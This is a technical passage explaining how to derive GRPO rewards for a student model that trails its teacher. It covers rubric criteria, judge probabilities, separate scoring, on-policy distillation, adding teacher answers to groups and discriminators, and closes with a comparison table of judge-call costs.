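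Fixed references can still become too easy as the student improves, as they did for Beam. A set that includes a few references well above the student's starting level should stay useful for longer.

### Keeping the teacher as the standard

If the goal is to match the teacher, developers may want to keep the teacher's answer as the reference. The judge then has to record by how much each student answer loses.

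A five-level scale is the simplest option. If the judge rates A and B as slight losses and the others as clear losses, the scale separates 12 of the 28 pairs.

#### Scoring each criterion

Splitting the verdict into several criteria gives a finer scale. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists the important differences between two answers, writes criteria based on them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward is the weighted average of these scores.

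With four equally weighted criteria, A might lose slightly on accuracy and tie on the rest, scoring −0.25. H might lose clearly on accuracy and coverage and slightly on the other two, scoring −1.5. Two answers that would both count as clear losses overall can therefore earn different rewards.

A model trained this way averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored each answer separately and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. Most of the lead over the conventional reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. The reference was a random answer from the student's own group, so the experiment doesn't show how well the criteria would separate answers that all lose badly to a teacher's.

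#### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it outputs one, so developers can use the student's probability of winning as the reward. If response A has an 8% chance of winning and response H has a 0.1% chance, GRPO can use the difference even though both would normally lose.

This works poorly if the judge reasons before giving its verdict. By the end of its reasoning, it has usually written which answer is better, so the verdict itself is almost certain. The uncertainty now lies in which line of reasoning the judge happens to write:

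$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{win} \mid z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible piece of reasoning and $P(z)$ is the chance that the judge writes it. Each $P(\text{win} \mid z)$ is close to 0 or 1, so a single run usually gives both A and H a reward near 0.

Averaging over many runs would recover the 8%, but it would take a lot of compute. Sixteen runs per answer would require 128 judge calls for the group, and A would still have about a one-in-four chance of winning none of its 16.

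*RRC* found this saturation in a judge that reasoned before rating single answers, with 88% of its probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9. Removing the reasoning didn't help consistently. The student's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 35.1% when the larger judge rated answers without reasoning and 35.8% when it reasoned first.

#### Scoring each answer separately

A judge can also score each answer on its own, which takes only eight calls. Suppose it gives A 7 out of 10; B, C and D 6 each; E, F and G 5 each; and H 2. A's advantage is +1.26 and H's is −2.33, so training usefully pushes hardest away from H's misreading. But if the scores typically vary by a point when the judge grades the same answer again, the order of the other seven answers is unreliable.

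Zhang and colleagues explain that this gets worse as the student improves, because its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Random variation in the judge's scores can then be as large as the differences between the answers, and GRPO magnifies both when it divides by the standard deviation.

In the main experiment, an agent trained on separate scores won 16.4% of its comparisons, the same as before training, while the agent trained with the tournament won 41.8%. However, the experiment favored the tournament because the tournament's judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the other judge saw only the final answers.

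Separate scores may work better for a weak student, because its answers probably vary more in quality. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell et al., 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write long stories, using a judge that scored each story on 16 main criteria. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's score from 18.5 to 49.7, as measured by a different judge, while human-written stories scored 68.7. The rewards were therefore useful even though the student started far below the human standard.

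Developers can also base the criteria on the teacher's answer. For example, a model could list ten points that the teacher covers, and the judge could count how many of them each student answer includes. If A covers nine and H covers one, the judge can score A higher without deciding whether either beats the teacher. Using the same list throughout training would also keep the standard fixed.

However, any mistakes in the teacher's answer become requirements, and good points it missed earn nothing. *Open Rubric System* also warns that criteria modelled on an ideal answer may not suit open-ended tasks, where the right trade-offs depend on context. Its judge scored 86.2% on RewardBench v2, a test of judging accuracy, when it wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, and 90.7% when it also saw the two answers.

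### Learning from the teacher's answers

The student can also learn directly from the teacher's answers. The simplest way is imitation, in which developers fine-tune the student on those answers. Experiments by Razin and colleagues showed that some supervised training can help a model that rarely earns a reward.

Imitation can also make a model worse. When Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned their model on human-written stories, its score fell from 18.5 to −60.6 and its stories became far too long. This may be an extreme case, since a teacher model's answers are probably closer to what the student would write than published fiction is.

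#### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A common reward for each token is

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

Here each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. The reward is negative when the teacher gives a token a lower probability than the student does. In answer A, the wrong date would probably get a low reward, while most of the text would get a reward close to zero. The student therefore learns where it went wrong, which it can't learn from a verdict on the whole answer.

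This method doesn't need a judge, but it needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, which many commercial models don't provide. It is easiest to use when both models split text into the same tokens. Because the student is trained to match the teacher, it may also pick up the teacher's flaws.

#### Adding the teacher's answer to the group

*POLARIS* adds a human-written story to each group of five student stories, and the same approach could work with a teacher's answer. The judge scores all six stories, but the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come only from the student's five. This prevents the human story's high score from making all the student's stories look below average. If the human story's score is $r^*$, its advantage is

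$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps, so imitation has little effect at first. With the example scores above, a teacher answer scoring 9 out of 10 would have an advantage of 1.08 at full weight, slightly less than A's 1.26.

Plain wins and losses wouldn't work here, because the standard deviation of eight losses is zero. If the teacher's answer earned 1 and counted towards the average and standard deviation, every student answer would have the same advantage, −0.35, so the student would only learn to imitate the teacher.

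The human stories raised the overall score slightly, from 49.7 to 52.1. The score rose more for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words, from 37.7 to 44.1, although no training story was longer than 4,000 words. Rajendhran and colleagues ran each version only once, so the evidence is preliminary.

#### Training a discriminator

Adversarial distillation replaces the judge with a discriminator, a model trained to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator gives each answer a score $D$, and its training minimizes

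$$\log\left(1 + e^{D_{\text{student}} - D_{\text{teacher}}}\right)$$

This loss falls as the teacher's score rises above the student's. Even if the teacher always scores higher, the student's answers can still receive different scores, perhaps −2 for A and −6 for H. GRPO compares the student's scores only with each other, so the student can learn without beating the teacher.

However, the scores may not reflect quality. The discriminator learns to separate student answers from teacher answers, and its training doesn't require it to put A above H. If the teacher always uses headings, the discriminator may learn to look for headings, and the student will learn to add them. Training the student to imitate the teacher first can remove such obvious differences. Developers also need to keep updating the discriminator as the student changes.

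### Choosing a method

When a student is far behind its teacher, scoring each of its answers separately against detailed criteria is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute and the standard stays fixed. If the scores start to bunch together, comparing the student's answers with each other will probably give a clearer signal. If the goal is to match the teacher and the teacher's probabilities are available, on-policy distillation is worth trying first.

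The table shows the number of judge calls for a group of eight, with one call per comparison or score.

| Method | Judge calls | Most useful when | Fixed standard? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group member | 7 | The budget is small | No | Depends on which answer is drawn |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | Answers are close in quality | No | An early mistake can eliminate a good answer |
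| All pairs | 28 | Answers are close and groups are small | No | Cost grows quickly with group size |
| Three graded references | 24 | Weaker models' answers are available | Yes | References can become too easy |
| Teacher, with several criteria | 8 | The student loses by varying amounts | Yes | Very weak answers may all get the lowest scores |
| Separate scores | 8 | Answers vary widely in quality | Yes | Scores bunch together as answers improve |
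| On-policy distillation | 0 | The teacher's probabilities are available | Yes, the teacher | Copies the teacher's habits |
| Teacher's answer added to the group | 9 | The student rarely writes a good answer | Yes, with separate scores | Needs graded rewards to rank the student's answers |
| Discriminator | 8, by the discriminator | Only the teacher's text is available | No, it changes during training | May reward style instead of quality |
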